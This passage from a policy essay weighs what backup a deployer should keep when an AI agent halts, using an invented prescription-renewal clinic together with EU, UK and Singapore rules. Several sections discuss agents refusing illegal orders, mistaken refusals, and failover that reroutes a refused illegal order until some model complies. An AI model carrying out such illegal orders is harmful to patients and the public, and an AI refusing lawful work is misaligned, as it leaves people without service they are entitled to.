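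### Choosing the second system

The cheapest second system is usually an older model from the same vendor, because the contract and most of the connections already exist. A model from another vendor protects against more kinds of halt but needs its own contract, connections and tests. Fixed-rule software, which uses no AI model, can do much less but has the least in common with the agent.

| Cause of the halt | Older model, same vendor | Another vendor's model | Fixed-rule software |
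|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor withdraws its newest model | Works | Works | Works |
| Vendor's whole service fails | Probably stops | Works unless the vendors share a supplier | Works if it runs on the clinic's computers |
| Agent misreads a new legal rule | May refuse too | May refuse too | Keeps running, legally or not |
| Patient's case is difficult | Probably struggles | May struggle | Refers the patient to a clinician |

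For the clinic company, fixed-rule software could grant a seven-day extension of an unchanged prescription, where the law allows it. Suppose this works for 70 percent of requests and the software costs $20,000 a month to maintain. If the AI agents stopped completely, clinicians would receive 41 requests an hour instead of 137. Under the square-root staffing rule, the company would need 12 seats instead of 33, and it would save a net $342,000 a month instead of losing $404,500.

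The saving holds only for short suspensions, because each extension lasts a week and the patient then needs another. During an 18-day suspension, a patient whose tablets ran out on the first day would need three extensions, which a regulator might not permit. The software also has no way to reject an instruction, so if a new law banned automatic extensions, it would keep granting them until someone switched it off.

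Writing a backup program used to be expensive, but Shape of Code points out that language models have greatly reduced the cost. A company that uses a language model to write one should have someone check the rules carefully. If the agent runs on the same model, the backup could contain the same mistakes as the agent.

### When the agent has refused

Ordinary failover software sends a request to a second system whenever the first one doesn't complete it. This is the right response to a crash, but after a lawful refusal, the software would keep passing the illegal order along until some system carried it out. In the invented example, the second agent might receive and follow the instruction to steer patients to one drug maker's product. The company could then use the backup rule as an excuse for having bought an AI henchman.

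Fable 5 already has a fallback that looks similar. When its classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 4.8. This makes sense because the classifier is meant to limit what a very capable model might do, and a less capable model can do less harm with the same request. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an order to take part in an illegal scheme, which is just as illegal for a weaker model.

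The agent therefore has to record why it stopped, and the failover software has to treat a refusal differently from a crash. In the clinic company's case, a refusal should suspend the new instructions. Someone who had no part in writing them would compare them with the last version the agent followed without objection, and the second agent would start from that older version. It could then do the lawful part of the work, renewing each patient's existing drug, so the man with epilepsy would get his tablets without the drug maker gaining anything.

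Whoever makes the comparison should not report to the people behind the scheme. A large company could give the job to its compliance office, but a small clinic might have to pay an outsider. The backup should do nothing when a task, such as forging an invoice, has no lawful part to finish.

Mistaken refusals are harder to handle. If an agent refuses an order as illegal, the company might ask a second model to check, but two models can be confidently wrong about the same thing, so a second refusal would prove little. Agreement to carry out the order would prove even less if the company chose the second model because it rarely refused. A qualified person has to decide whether the order is legal, and until then the second agent can do the undisputed work.

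### Handing over a half-finished task

Whoever takes over needs to know how far the agent got. The agent should save its progress after each step, in a place that stays available if the vendor fails and in a form that a clinician or a different model can read. For a renewal, it should save the patient's request, the answers about side effects, the result of the drug check and the next step. If each renewal takes ten minutes, only about 23 are in progress at any moment, so the company would lose little by starting them again. It would lose far more by restarting a patient's insurance appeal that an agent had worked on for three weeks.

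The record of actions already taken matters more for short tasks. If the agent sends a renewal to the pharmacy and stops before recording it, a clinician who sees no entry will send the renewal again. To prevent this, the agent should record that it is about to send a renewal, send it under a unique number, and then record the pharmacy's confirmation. If the confirmation is missing, the clinician asks the pharmacy about that number. The pharmacy's system can also reject a second order with the same number.

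The backup needs its own logins before the halt, because the pharmacy network may take days to approve a new user. The company should shut off the first agent's access before activating the backup's. Otherwise, a first agent that had only frozen may resume and send the same renewals as the backup. If a government has ordered a model's withdrawal, the company must not use the same model through another supplier.

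All of this has to fit into the time that the patient has. The handover is fast enough only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to transfer + time to finish < time until harm

Suppose the agent stops at 6 p.m. and the man with epilepsy has to collect his tablets before the pharmacy closes at nine. A refusal with a clear message can alert the company immediately, but a frozen agent may go unnoticed for an hour. Even after an alert, staff in OpenAI's September incident took two and a half hours to shut down the test, according to NDTV Profit. At that pace, an immediate alert would leave the clinic company half an hour to transfer the case and send the renewal.

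If there isn't enough time, the task needs a safe resting state, in which it can wait without getting worse. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed, since a train can wait safely at a red signal. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so when the two programs controlling the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 gave different results, the system disconnected and the crew relied on backup procedures to fly and land safely. Most renewals can safely wait a few days. For a patient with no tablets left, the closest equivalent to a resting state is a short emergency supply, which someone has to authorise before the agent stops.

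There seem to be no published costs for handover systems of this kind, and the invented company's $75,000 a month is a guess. For a small clinic, the handover cost could easily matter more than the price of the second agent. Much of it probably comes from building and testing the connections, so clinics that use the same records software could share it.

### Designing the work to need less backup

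An agent that checks whether a task is legal before starting it can refuse while the people involved still have time to make other arrangements. For the cattle lorry, this means comparing the planned trip with the legal driving hours before anyone loads the animals. The check costs little, but it can't catch an illegal order that arrives later or a fact that the agent discovers halfway through. It also helps less with a continuous service, because patients will still need tomorrow's renewals if the clinic company's agent refuses to start them.

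Splitting the work at safe points limits what a later refusal can disrupt. The clinic company could apply new instructions only between renewals, so that the instructions never change partway through a patient's request. A haulier could divide a long trip at places where the animals can rest and another driver can take over. This may lengthen the trip, and the haulier has to pay for the stops even when the agent works perfectly.

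Reversible steps help when the agent finds a problem after it has acted. The company could have the pharmacy hold each non-urgent order for an hour before filling it, so a clinician could cancel a bad batch. But nobody can undo a dose once a patient has swallowed the tablet, and an hour's delay could harm a patient who needs the drug tonight.

The clinic company could probably save the most by renewing prescriptions earlier. If a fifth of patients need their renewal on the day they ask, square-root staffing gives eight seats to cover them when the agent stops completely. If the agent contacted patients a week before their tablets ran out and cut that share to a twentieth, three seats would be enough. The company would save $182,500 a month, less the small cost of the reminders. But a week's supply would not last through an 18-day suspension, and some patients will ignore every reminder until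 they are down to their last tablet.

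## Matching the requirement to how critical the task is

A law could require a backup for the patients who are down to their last tablet and let the others wait until the agent is working again. This would be a proportionality test, a rule that sets the required backup by weighing the harm it would prevent against its cost. To apply the test, a regulator needs a way to decide which tasks can't wait.

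### Measuring criticality

The criticality of a task is how much harm a halt does, how soon, and whether anyone can undo it. The harm also depends on whether the person affected can get the same thing elsewhere. One way to combine these factors is

expected harm from a halt of length t = L · q · P(T ≤ t)

L is the size of the loss, with extra weight for irreversible damage. q is the chance that no substitute is available, and T is the time between the halt and the harm.

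Multiplying the factors works better than adding points for each. The man with epilepsy and a patient who has three weeks of tablets left may risk the same seizure, so L is the same for both. In a one-day halt, P(T ≤ t) is close to 1 for the man and close to 0 for the second patient. A points system would still give the second patient a middling score because a seizure is serious, and the company would pay for a backup that he doesn't need.

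A substitute should lower q only if it would still be available during the same halt. A pharmacist who can supply a few days' tablets in an emergency probably would be, but another clinic might not be if its agent runs on the same model.

T also determines what kind of backup a deployer needs. If harm begins within minutes, as with an emergency call, somebody must already be on duty. If it begins the next day, the deployer may have time to call people in. If it begins in three weeks, a written plan is probably enough.

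Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, proposes a similar test for human oversight of banks' agents in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times. His factors are customer impact, the value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. He doesn't list time, which may matter most for a backup but matters less for oversight because a payment can often wait for a reviewer.

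### The targeted rule in figures

Suppose 15 percent of the clinic company's patients in the invented example need their renewal on the day they ask, or about 20.5 urgent requests an hour. In a total stop, these requests put a load of 4.1 on the backup, and square-root staffing gives seven seats instead of the 33 that would cover every renewal. With seven seats, the company saves a net $544,500 a month, about 60 percent of its gross saving.

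With seven seats, urgent patients wait an average of 38 seconds. With five, they would wait about eight minutes, which is soon enough for anyone who needs tablets by the evening. So the speed of service hardly justifies the two extra seats, but the length of the stop might, because patients who could wait on the first day become urgent as their tablets run out. The table assumes that the other 85 percent have up to three weeks of tablets left, spread evenly, and that clinicians use quiet moments to renew whichever prescription will run out next, dropping that work when an urgent request arrives.

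| Seats (invented example) | Average wait for urgent patients | Length of stop the seats can cover | Net saving per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 minutes | 1.6 days | $617,500 |
| 7 | 38 seconds | 5.2 days | $544,500 |
| 15 | Under a second | 19.6 days | $252,500 |
| 33 | Under a second | No limit | −$404,500 |

Fifteen seats would have covered the 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5, but the company doesn't need to keep all 15 filled. With seven, it has five days to find more clinicians, and adding ten seats then, which takes 50 people, would be enough to last the 18 days. If the company keeps 50 of its other clinicians in practice, at $1,000 a month each, its net saving falls only to $494,500, not counting any appointments it cancels during the suspension. A targeted rule should therefore require a small team on duty and a tested plan to enlarge it.

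### What the harm has to be worth

Whether seven seats are worth $255,500 a month depends on how often the agent stops. With one hour of total stop a month, the seats pay for themselves if each missed urgent renewal would do about $12,400 of harm. That rises to $17,300 if the company would not otherwise spend the $100,000 on handover and practice. The other 26 seats cost $949,000 a month and would serve about 116 routine renewals in that hour, so they pay for themselves if each delayed routine renewal would do about $8,150 of harm.

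The two thresholds are fairly close because a clinician spends 12 minutes on either kind of renewal, but the harms differ. A seizure at the wheel could easily cost more than $12,400, while an hour's delay would do almost no harm to a patient with three weeks of tablets left.

Even the urgent seats are hard to justify if each of the agent's stops lasts only an hour, because most patients who need tablets that night could still get them once the agent was running again. If only one in ten would miss a dose, each missed dose would have to cause about $124,000 of harm to justify the seats. A single twelve-hour stop each year would put as many urgent renewals at risk as a one-hour stop each month, but far more patients would miss a dose.

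The case for the seats is much stronger if the agent is down for 1 percent of the year, in one stop of about three and a half days. The thresholds fall to about $1,700 for an urgent renewal and $1,100 for a routine one. Seven seats can cover a stop of that length. A routine patient who gets his tablets a few days late, but before he runs out, still loses far less than $1,100.

### Where existing rules draw the line

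Regulators already impose stricter duties on higher-stakes tasks, though few require a working substitute. The table compares two EU laws, an engineering standard, a British statute and guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), a financial regulator.

| Rule | What triggers the duty | Backup or plan |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | The system belongs to a high-risk class | Resilience, with backup as one option |
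| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Exit plans: the function is critical or important to a financial firm | Tested exit plan, plus a general duty to keep spare computing capacity |
| IEC 61508, on electronic safety systems | A hazard needs a certain reduction in risk | Spare hardware, in many designs, at higher levels |
| Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 | Work creates a risk to health or safety | Any precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate |
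| MAS guidelines on AI | AI could do material harm | Contingency plans for high-risk AI, in the draft |

The AI Act classifies AI systems by their use. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that only high-risk systems must meet the requirements of Article 15. These systems include AI that scores people's credit or sorts emergency calls, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. The requirements do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

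The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. It adds that technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, "may" achieve this, so a provider can comply in some other way. *Recital 75*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation. The hypothetical renewal agent could interrupt its operation perfectly and still leave the man with epilepsy without tablets.

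Article 15 also mainly covers how providers design their systems, but only the deployer can put clinicians on standby. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, so the Act can cause a halt without requiring anyone to prepare for it.

DORA, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, comes closer to requiring a backup. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter I* defines a function as critical or important if its disruption would materially impair a firm's finances, the soundness or continuity of its services, or its compliance with financial law. When a firm buys computer services for such a function, it needs an exit strategy that allows for the supplier's failure. Springlex's *Article 28 General principles* (2022) requires the firm to document and test its exit plans, identify alternatives, and be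 able to leave the supplier without harming service to its clients.

Besides written plans, DORA requires all but the smallest firms to keep redundant computing capacity adequate for their needs (Article 12). But spare servers don't help when an agent refuses an order, because the original servers are still working. DORA's definition of a critical function is also poorly suited to protecting patients. A few hundred missed renewals might not materially impair a company that handles 100,000 a month, even if some of those patients ended up in hospital.

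Under IEC 61508, engineers estimate how often a hazard would cause harm without protection and how often harm would be tolerable. The ratio determines the required safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a protective system that rarely has to act, SIL 1 means it fails between 1 and 10 percent of the times it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter. If a complete one-hour outage would put 20 urgent renewals at risk and a regulator would tolerate one missed, the backup may fail 5 percent of the time, which falls within SIL 1. The standard covers electronic systems, not clinicians, but a regulator could use the same calculation.

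Higher levels can require duplicate hardware. Under one of the standard's methods, if between 60 and 90 percent of a complex component's failures are either safe or detected, a single unit is acceptable at SIL 1, but SIL 2 requires one spare and SIL 3 requires two. However, engineers usually count a failure as safe if it shuts the machine down. That makes sense for a factory press, but shutting down a prescription service may be dangerous.

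British safety law requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", without setting classes or levels. Courts interpret that phrase with the help of *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when an unsupported part of a roadway collapsed. An employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, and the employer must show this. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* draws on the same approach to suggest how far the AI Act's duties should go.

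No statute defines how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, has mentioned factors of about two for low risks to the public and about ten for high ones. With a factor of ten and a one-hour total stoppage each month, the clinic company would have to provide the seven urgent seats if each missed renewal did at least $1,240 of harm. It would have to provide the other 26 only if each delayed routine renewal did at least $815 of harm, which is still far more than an hour's wait could plausibly do. So even a test that deliberately favours safety would not require a full backup here.

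Under guidelines MAS published on 7 October 2026, institutions must assess the consequences of poor AI performance and how autonomous the system is, then scale their controls to the risk, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. Basic policies are enough for uses such as proofreading emails, while credit decisions need stricter controls. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, an institution should consider limiting, suspending or replacing a supplier's AI if it is too risky; only replacing it would keep the work going.

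The November 2025 draft of the guidelines called for contingency plans for high-risk AI, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. An industry handbook, described in Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*, also recommends contingency plans before deployment. A plan could include standby staff, but having a written plan does not by itself ensure that prescriptions get renewed. Firms have some time to prepare, since the rules on oversight and risk management take effect on 7 October 2027 and those on controls over the AI life cycle a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents.

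The British test seems the best way to decide how much backup to require for AI agents, because it weighs harm against cost and favours safety. Its weakness is that every deployer has to do the analysis, which a small clinic may not be able to afford. A regulator could instead do the analysis once for each class of task and publish the result. It could also adopt DORA's requirement that firms test their plans.

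### Mislabelled tasks

A targeted rule depends on accurate labels, and regulators can choose the wrong criteria for them. The MAS draft based the seriousness of an AI risk on impact, complexity and reliance. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 financial and related firms in Asia, objected that complexity is a poor guide because a simple model can seriously harm clients, while a complex internal tool may do little harm. It added that labelling every agent complex makes the label less useful.

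ASIFMA's members would benefit from lighter rules, but the point is sound for backups. A task's complexity may affect how often an agent halts, but it doesn't change the harm to a patient who goes without tablets. A regulator can directly measure how often the agent halts.

Mistakes about individual patients matter too. Suppose the company's system misses a tenth of urgent renewals and wrongly marks a tenth of routine ones as urgent. In each hour of a total stop, two urgent patients would be in the wrong queue and about 12 routine patients would join the urgent one. The company would need nine seats instead of seven, and its net saving would fall to $471,500 a month. The extra seats would not help the two patients the system had missed, so the company should lower its threshold for marking a renewal as urgent. Even if it treated 30 percent of renewals as urgent, which would require 12 seats,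 it would still save $362,000 a month.

Deployers also have a financial reason to label urgent tasks as routine. If the clinic company claimed that only 5 percent of its renewals were urgent, it would need three seats and save another $146,000 a month, or about $1.75 million a year. If a regulator inspected a quarter of companies each year and always caught false labels, the fine would have to exceed $7 million to make lying unprofitable.

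The legal tests leave room for this. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a provider can decide that a system on the high-risk list does not pose a significant risk, provided it documents its reasons. DORA and the MAS guidelines also rely heavily on firms' own assessments. A regulator could reduce the temptation to label urgent cases routine by defining urgency with a fact outside the company's control, such as the number of days since the pharmacy last dispensed the drug. After a stop, it could also check whether patients labelled routine had gone without the drug.

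Classifying tasks by how critical they are also costs money. ASIFMA warned that keeping a full record of every AI use could discourage firms from adopting new uses, and asked for shorter records for low-risk ones. The same approach would suit a backup rule. For an agent that drafts marketing copy, a one-line note that an outage would harm nobody would be enough.

ASIFMA also asked when MAS would expect a true kill switch, which disables a system immediately, and when other controls such as fallback routing would be enough. A backup rule should not let a firm rely on a kill switch alone for a critical task, because shutting the system down without a fallback route would leave people unserved.

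### Small harms and late surprises

Many small harms can add up to more than one large one, and a rule based only on the worst-off person will miss them. In the clinic company's case, the total is still small. If an hour's delay costs each routine patient $5 of inconvenience, a complete one-hour stoppage costs 116 patients about $580. An extra seat costs $36,500 a month and handles five renewals in that hour, so it would have to prevent $7,300 of harm per renewal to justify its cost.

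The answer changes when one person can help thousands of people at once. Suppose an agent stops while sending wages to 10,000 workers, and a payroll clerk on standby can release the whole batch. With one such halt a month, the clerk's seat is worth its cost if a late payment costs each worker at least $3.65. No single worker's loss looks critical, but together the losses justify the seat. A regulator should therefore compare the cost of a seat with the total harm it would prevent.

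Small harms can also add up across deployers. If 500 firms use the same model and the harm from each firm's halt falls just below the threshold for requiring a backup, withdrawing the model could do great harm, yet no firm would have a duty to prepare. DORA addresses part of this problem by requiring financial firms to consider, before signing a contract, whether it adds to the concentration of risk in a few suppliers. But one small firm can't do much about concentration, and its regulator would have to look at the whole market.

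Some tasks become urgent only after the agent stops. A patient with two weeks of tablets may lose them on a train, which nobody can predict when labelling tasks in advance. Patients therefore need a phone number that reaches a person and doesn't depend on the agent. At the start of a stop, seven clinicians can handle 35 renewals an hour, and about 20 come from the urgent list, so they can also help 14 patients an hour who call with a good reason. This spare capacity shrinks as the stop goes on.

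Other surprises affect everybody at once. During a heatwave, a routine delivery of bottled water could become urgent for a whole town. A few spare clinicians wouldn't help, so a regulator would need the power to reclassify a task temporarily. The deployer would then have to enlarge its team quickly, which it could do only if the plan already named the people to call.

### Leaving it to liability

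A legislature could avoid classifying tasks and simply make deployers pay for the harm their halts cause. American law has a well-known formula for this, from a case about a missing member of staff. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke adrift in New York harbour and sank after its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that failing to take a precaution is negligent if

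B < P·L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. He held that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, and went no further than that.

The result of the Hand formula depends on which precaution a court considers. If a patient's lawyer argues that the clinic company should have kept a full backup of 33 seats, that precaution will probably fail the test, though a backup of seven seats might pass. A court would do better to apply the formula to each additional seat.

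Liability has an advantage over a mandate because the deployer knows its own costs and halt rates better than a regulator does. But the incentive works only if the company has to pay for most of the harm. In the earlier illustration, one total stop a year costs the company $1 million and costs patients and hospitals $4 million. Seven seats, with handover and practice, cost $4.27 million a year. If they would prevent the whole loss, the company gains from keeping them only when it expects to pay for more than four fifths of the harm to others. Many patients will never sue, and some who do will struggle to prove that a late tablet caused their seizure.

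Juries may not apply Hand's formula either. O'Keefe and colleagues describe research in which jurors judging negligence gave much more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost or effectiveness. If hardly any deployers keep a backup, a jury may excuse one that didn't. Judges can resist this, as Hand did in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) when he held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios even though few tugs had them. A mandate would solve the problem more directly by making backups common.

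Insurance could help if insurers charged less to companies with a good backup. The workshop participants observed that insurers would need either to price AI risks accurately or to reduce them, for example by advising customers, and that it is unclear whether insurers can gather the data. Total stops make the problem worse. They are rare, so an insurer has few past claims to learn from, and the withdrawal of one model could bring claims from hundreds of customers in the same week. An insurer that can't tell a good backup from a bad one will charge the same for both, so its customers will have little reason to pay for the good one.

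Some firms also can't pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a small haulier carries dangerous chemicals and has a one-in-ten chance each year of a halt that does $5 million of harm to others. A backup costing $300,000 a year passes the Hand test, because the expected harm is $500,000. But if the haulier has only $1 million to lose, it expects to pay $100,000 a year and is better off without the backup. Compulsory insurance would compensate the victims, but it would make the haulier more careful only if the premium depended on having a backup.

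A mandate makes more sense than liability for tasks where a halt can quickly do severe and permanent harm. Compensation is a poor substitute for a life or someone's eyesight, and the firms may be insolvent by the time a court decides. For most other tasks, liability is cheaper and makes better use of what each deployer knows. A bank, for example, can decide for itself whether opening accounts overnight justifies a night shift.

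### Letting the duty relax

Agents are improving quickly, so a seat count fixed in law could soon be too high. Pan warns that agents act at machine speed under rules that still change at human speed. An obvious remedy is to let deployers keep fewer people as their measured halt rates fall.

That works for halts that come one at a time. If the clinic company's agent halts on 1 percent of renewals, the company records about 1,000 halts a month, and a regulator can tell quickly whether the rate is really falling. But these halts don't determine how many seats the company needs, because the seven seats it keeps for a total stop can handle them whether the rate is 1 percent or 10 percent.

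Total stops are much harder to measure. If an agent runs for n years without one, the true rate is below about 3/n a year, with 95 percent confidence. After one year without a total stop, the true rate could still be as high as three a year. To show that total stops happen less than once in ten years, the company would need about 30 years without one, and it will have replaced the agent many times by then. Combining one year of records from 30 companies doesn't help if they all use the same model, since withdrawing that model would stop them all.

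The regulator would do better to relax the duty when the company reduces the harm from a stop, because that reduction is easier to check. If early reminders cut urgent renewals from 15 percent of the total to 5 percent, pharmacy records will show the drop within months, and three seats will be enough. The company could also switch the agent off to test how much of the work its second system takes over.

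Rewarding low halt rates also favors agents that obey illegal orders, because they halt less often than agents that refuse them. The deployer of an AI henchman would therefore qualify for a smaller backup. To prevent this, the regulator could test each agent with sample illegal orders and allow no reduction in backup for any agent that carries them out. It should also disregard any fall in justified refusals when it calculates the reduction.

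The count should restart with each new version of the model, because the clean record came from the old one. The duty should also relax more slowly than it tightens, because dismissing people is easier than replacing them. The clinic company would save $73,000 a month almost immediately by dropping from seven seats to five. If the agent then got worse, the company would have to find and train ten clinicians to fill the two seats again.

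## Matching the requirement to how vulnerable the people affected are

A rule based on criticality sorts renewals by how soon the tablets run out, so it treats two patients with the same number of days left alike. Suppose two of the invented clinic company's patients take the same blood-thinning drug, and each has five days of tablets left when the agent stops on a Tuesday morning. One drives past the pharmacy every day, so a renewal that arrives on Thursday is a minor nuisance. The other lives alone, can't leave the house, and relies on a neighbour who collects her tablets on Tuesday afternoons. If her renewal isn't ready for that day's trip, she will go about two days without the drug before the neighbour's next trip. This will raise her risk of a stroke, and nobody will be at home to call an ambulance if she has one.

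Vulnerability is how much worse than average a person fares when the same task is interrupted. Criticality uses typical values for the size of the loss, the chance of having no substitute and the time until harm, and vulnerability adjusts them for a particular person. If the woman's loss would be twice the typical one and she is ten times as likely to have no substitute, her expected harm from a halt is 20 times the typical person's, even before allowing for her earlier deadline.

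Vulnerability can be lasting, such as a disability or frailty in old age, or situational, such as having no phone signal at home, living in a village with only one pharmacy, or relying on a neighbour who has gone on holiday. The company can find much of the lasting kind in its medical records, but situational vulnerability rarely appears there and can begin or end between two renewals. Even a recorded diagnosis doesn't show that a late renewal would cause a patient difficulty, because many disabled patients would cope perfectly well with one.

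### The eighth seat

Suppose another 4 percent of the company's renewals are routine but would put the patient at risk if delayed. Together with the 15 percent that can't wait, they would bring in 26 requests an hour during a total stop, enough work to fill 5.2 seats on average. Square-root staffing would then require eight seats instead of seven. The eighth seat costs $36,500 a month and lowers the net saving to $508,000, not counting the cost of identifying these patients.

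The company can easily afford that, but it is a lot of money per patient. Spread over 4,000 vulnerable renewals a month, the seat costs $9.13 per renewal, and the agent saves only $9. The agent and the extra seat together cost $40,500 a month, $500 more than the $40,000 it would cost for clinicians to do all 4,000 by hand.

So a permanent human service for these patients would cost about the same as a backup, and it would give the clinicians regular practice. But the patients might no longer be able to renew at midnight, and some would resent being moved off a service everyone else uses, so the company should let them choose.

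### Ofcom's rule on power cuts

British telephone companies already have to provide a backup that depends on who the customer is. A corded phone on a traditional landline works in a power cut because it draws power from the telephone exchange, but a phone that runs over broadband stops working because the router needs mains power. A binding rule, General Condition A3.2(b), requires providers to "take all necessary measures" to ensure uninterrupted access to the emergency services.

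In 2011 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, interpreted this as requiring a battery for every customer whose phone ran over a fibre line. Its *Protecting access to emergency organisations when there is a power cut* (2018) replaced that approach. Under the new guidance, providers should have at least one backup that lasts an hour or more and offer it free to customers who depend on their landline. They should also take steps to find those customers and keep track of changes in their circumstances, such as a move or an illness.

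Customers can qualify either because a disability makes them more reliant on the landline or because they have no other way to call for help, as they own no mobile or get no signal at home. The broadband company Gigaclear wanted to require both. That would have saved money in rural areas, but people without such a disability who have no signal also need to be able to call the fire brigade. BT, TalkTalk and the Post Office objected that people without a mobile could buy one. Ofcom replied that many of those who still had none probably faced barriers such as cost or unfamiliar technology.

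Even for people who qualify, the backup only has to connect them to the emergency services, not to the monitoring centres that answer personal alarms. Many frail people would miss those centres more. A trade body for the centres told Ofcom that they take more than 50 million calls a year and resolve at least 95 percent without an emergency call-out.

### What targeting saves

The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) checks official estimates of what British regulation costs business. RPC's *Protecting access to emergency organisations when there is a power cut* (2019) accepted Ofcom's assumption that 5 to 8 percent of 25.1 million properties would need a backup battery. At £10 each, the batteries would cost £13 million to £20 million over seven years, compared with £96 million under the earlier approach.

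The comparison is rough. Batteries for all 25.1 million properties would cost £251 million at £10 each, so the £96 million must be based on far fewer, and RPC's opinion doesn't explain why. The £10 may also be too low. A trade body told Ofcom that a unit would cost about £75 and a managed installation about £100, plus maintenance.

Whether targeting is worth the trouble depends on the price of the backup. If the aim is only to save money, a provider should check who qualifies when

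k < (1 − f)·c

where k is the cost of checking one household, c is the cost of a backup and f is the share of households that qualify. With f at 8 percent, a check can cost up to £9.20 if the backup costs £10, and up to £161 if it costs £175. Ofcom assured RPC that identifying customers would cost little.

Missed households also belong in the calculation. If the provider misses a share m of those who qualify, and each miss does an expected harm of H, targeting is better than covering everyone only when

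k + f·m·H < c·(1 − f·(1 − m))

Suppose a check costs £1 and the provider misses a third of the people who qualify. If a battery costs £10, covering everyone is better than targeting once H exceeds about £320. If it costs £175, the threshold is about £6,200. If a death counts as a loss of £2 million, roughly the value British officials use, £320 corresponds to a one-in-6,000 chance of a death over the life of the battery. A regulator should therefore be slow to limit a cheap backup to people who qualify.

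### Whether the backup reached the right people

No one seems to have published how many eligible customers received a backup. The evidence is discouraging on whether providers know which of their customers are vulnerable.

Providers keep a register of customers who get priority repairs because someone in the home is chronically ill, disabled or housebound. Ofcom cites 2013 figures suggesting that about 0.84 percent of BT's landline customers were registered, compared with only 0.09 percent of Virgin Media's. BT probably had older customers, but differences in health alone can't easily explain a ninefold gap. It probably also depended partly on how hard each company had looked for eligible customers.

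Virgin Media's later record supports that reading. Ofcom (2025) fined the company £23.8 million for how it treated telecare customers, who have home alarms for summoning help, while moving them to digital landlines. Between August 2022 and December 2023, it failed to properly identify and record many of these customers. It also disconnected some who didn't respond to its messages, so their alarms couldn't reach a monitoring centre, which put thousands at direct risk. The company later contacted 42,991 telecare customers to help them move.

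The fine was larger than the highest estimate of what the whole industry would spend on targeted batteries over seven years. The consumer group Which? complained that the fine had taken nearly two years. The case shows that a large provider failed at the step on which any targeted backup depends. It doesn't prove that people went without batteries, because Ofcom opened the case partly under the power-cut rule but found a breach of a separate duty to treat vulnerable customers fairly.

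In 2018 BT and TalkTalk argued against making every telecare user eligible for a free backup, and TalkTalk thought those most at risk would already be on the repair register. Ofcom kept being a telecare user as a sign of possible need but let each provider decide how to use it.

Providers have since promised, under the *Public Switched Telephone Network charter* as updated in August 2025, not to move a telecare user until someone has confirmed that the alarm works on the new line. They also promised to work towards batteries that last longer than the one-hour minimum. Ofcom has reminded them in an open letter that it can fine them up to 10 percent of relevant turnover for breaching its conditions.

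In *Further letter to communication providers*, Ofcom's enforcement director (Lusty, 2026) reported that the latest compliance check had found nothing that warranted a targeted investigation. But the findings concern how providers monitor emergency calls, make test calls and pass on a caller's location. A company could do all of that well and still not know which customers need a battery, so the check is no evidence that the problem has gone away.

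### Mobile masts and the limits of targeting

Most households have a working mobile phone and so don't qualify for a free battery, but mobile masts need electricity too. Ofcom's *Mobile RAN power resilience* (2025) modelled a UK-wide power cut and estimated that about two thirds of people could still call the emergency services for up to an hour. About 20 percent of masts had an hour of backup power, and 5 percent had six hours.

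The mobile phone that keeps a household off the list can therefore fail in the same power cut as the landline. Checking the signal on an ordinary day won't reveal this common-cause failure. Some landline providers even supply backup handsets that use the mobile network.

A mast serves everyone in range, so an operator can't back it up only for vulnerable customers. Ofcom estimated that an hour of backup at every mast would cost £1.1 billion to £2.2 billion, and four hours would cost £2.2 billion to £4.4 billion. Backing up just one operator's network, so that almost anyone could make an emergency call for up to four hours, would cost about £1 billion. That option limits the service the backup provides rather than the people it covers, so operators don't have to identify vulnerable customers.

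These figures cover only costs, as Ofcom did not estimate the value of the benefits. It suggested that backup might not be worth the cost in places that rarely lose power. About 90 percent of power cuts last between three minutes and three hours, though bad storms can cause longer ones. Other countries vary the requirement by location. Norway requires operators to fund two hours of backup at most masts and four in rural areas, while Australia pays for 12 hours at selected sites.

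Virgin Media O2 told Ofcom that requiring an hour of backup at every mast would be disproportionate and asked for a more targeted approach. Ofcom's revised guidance of June 2026 largely takes that approach. According to ISPreview's *Ofcom Update Guidance on Power Backup and Resilience in UK Mobile Networks* (2026), operators must plan for outages they can reasonably expect, which "could include considering communities that may be particularly vulnerable". Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* notes that the guidance sets no fixed number of hours for masts, whereas about four hours is good practice for the street cabinets that serve landlines. Without a fixed number or a duty to say which communities count, operators will find it easy to claim that they have complied.

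### AI law, financial rules and the right to reach a human

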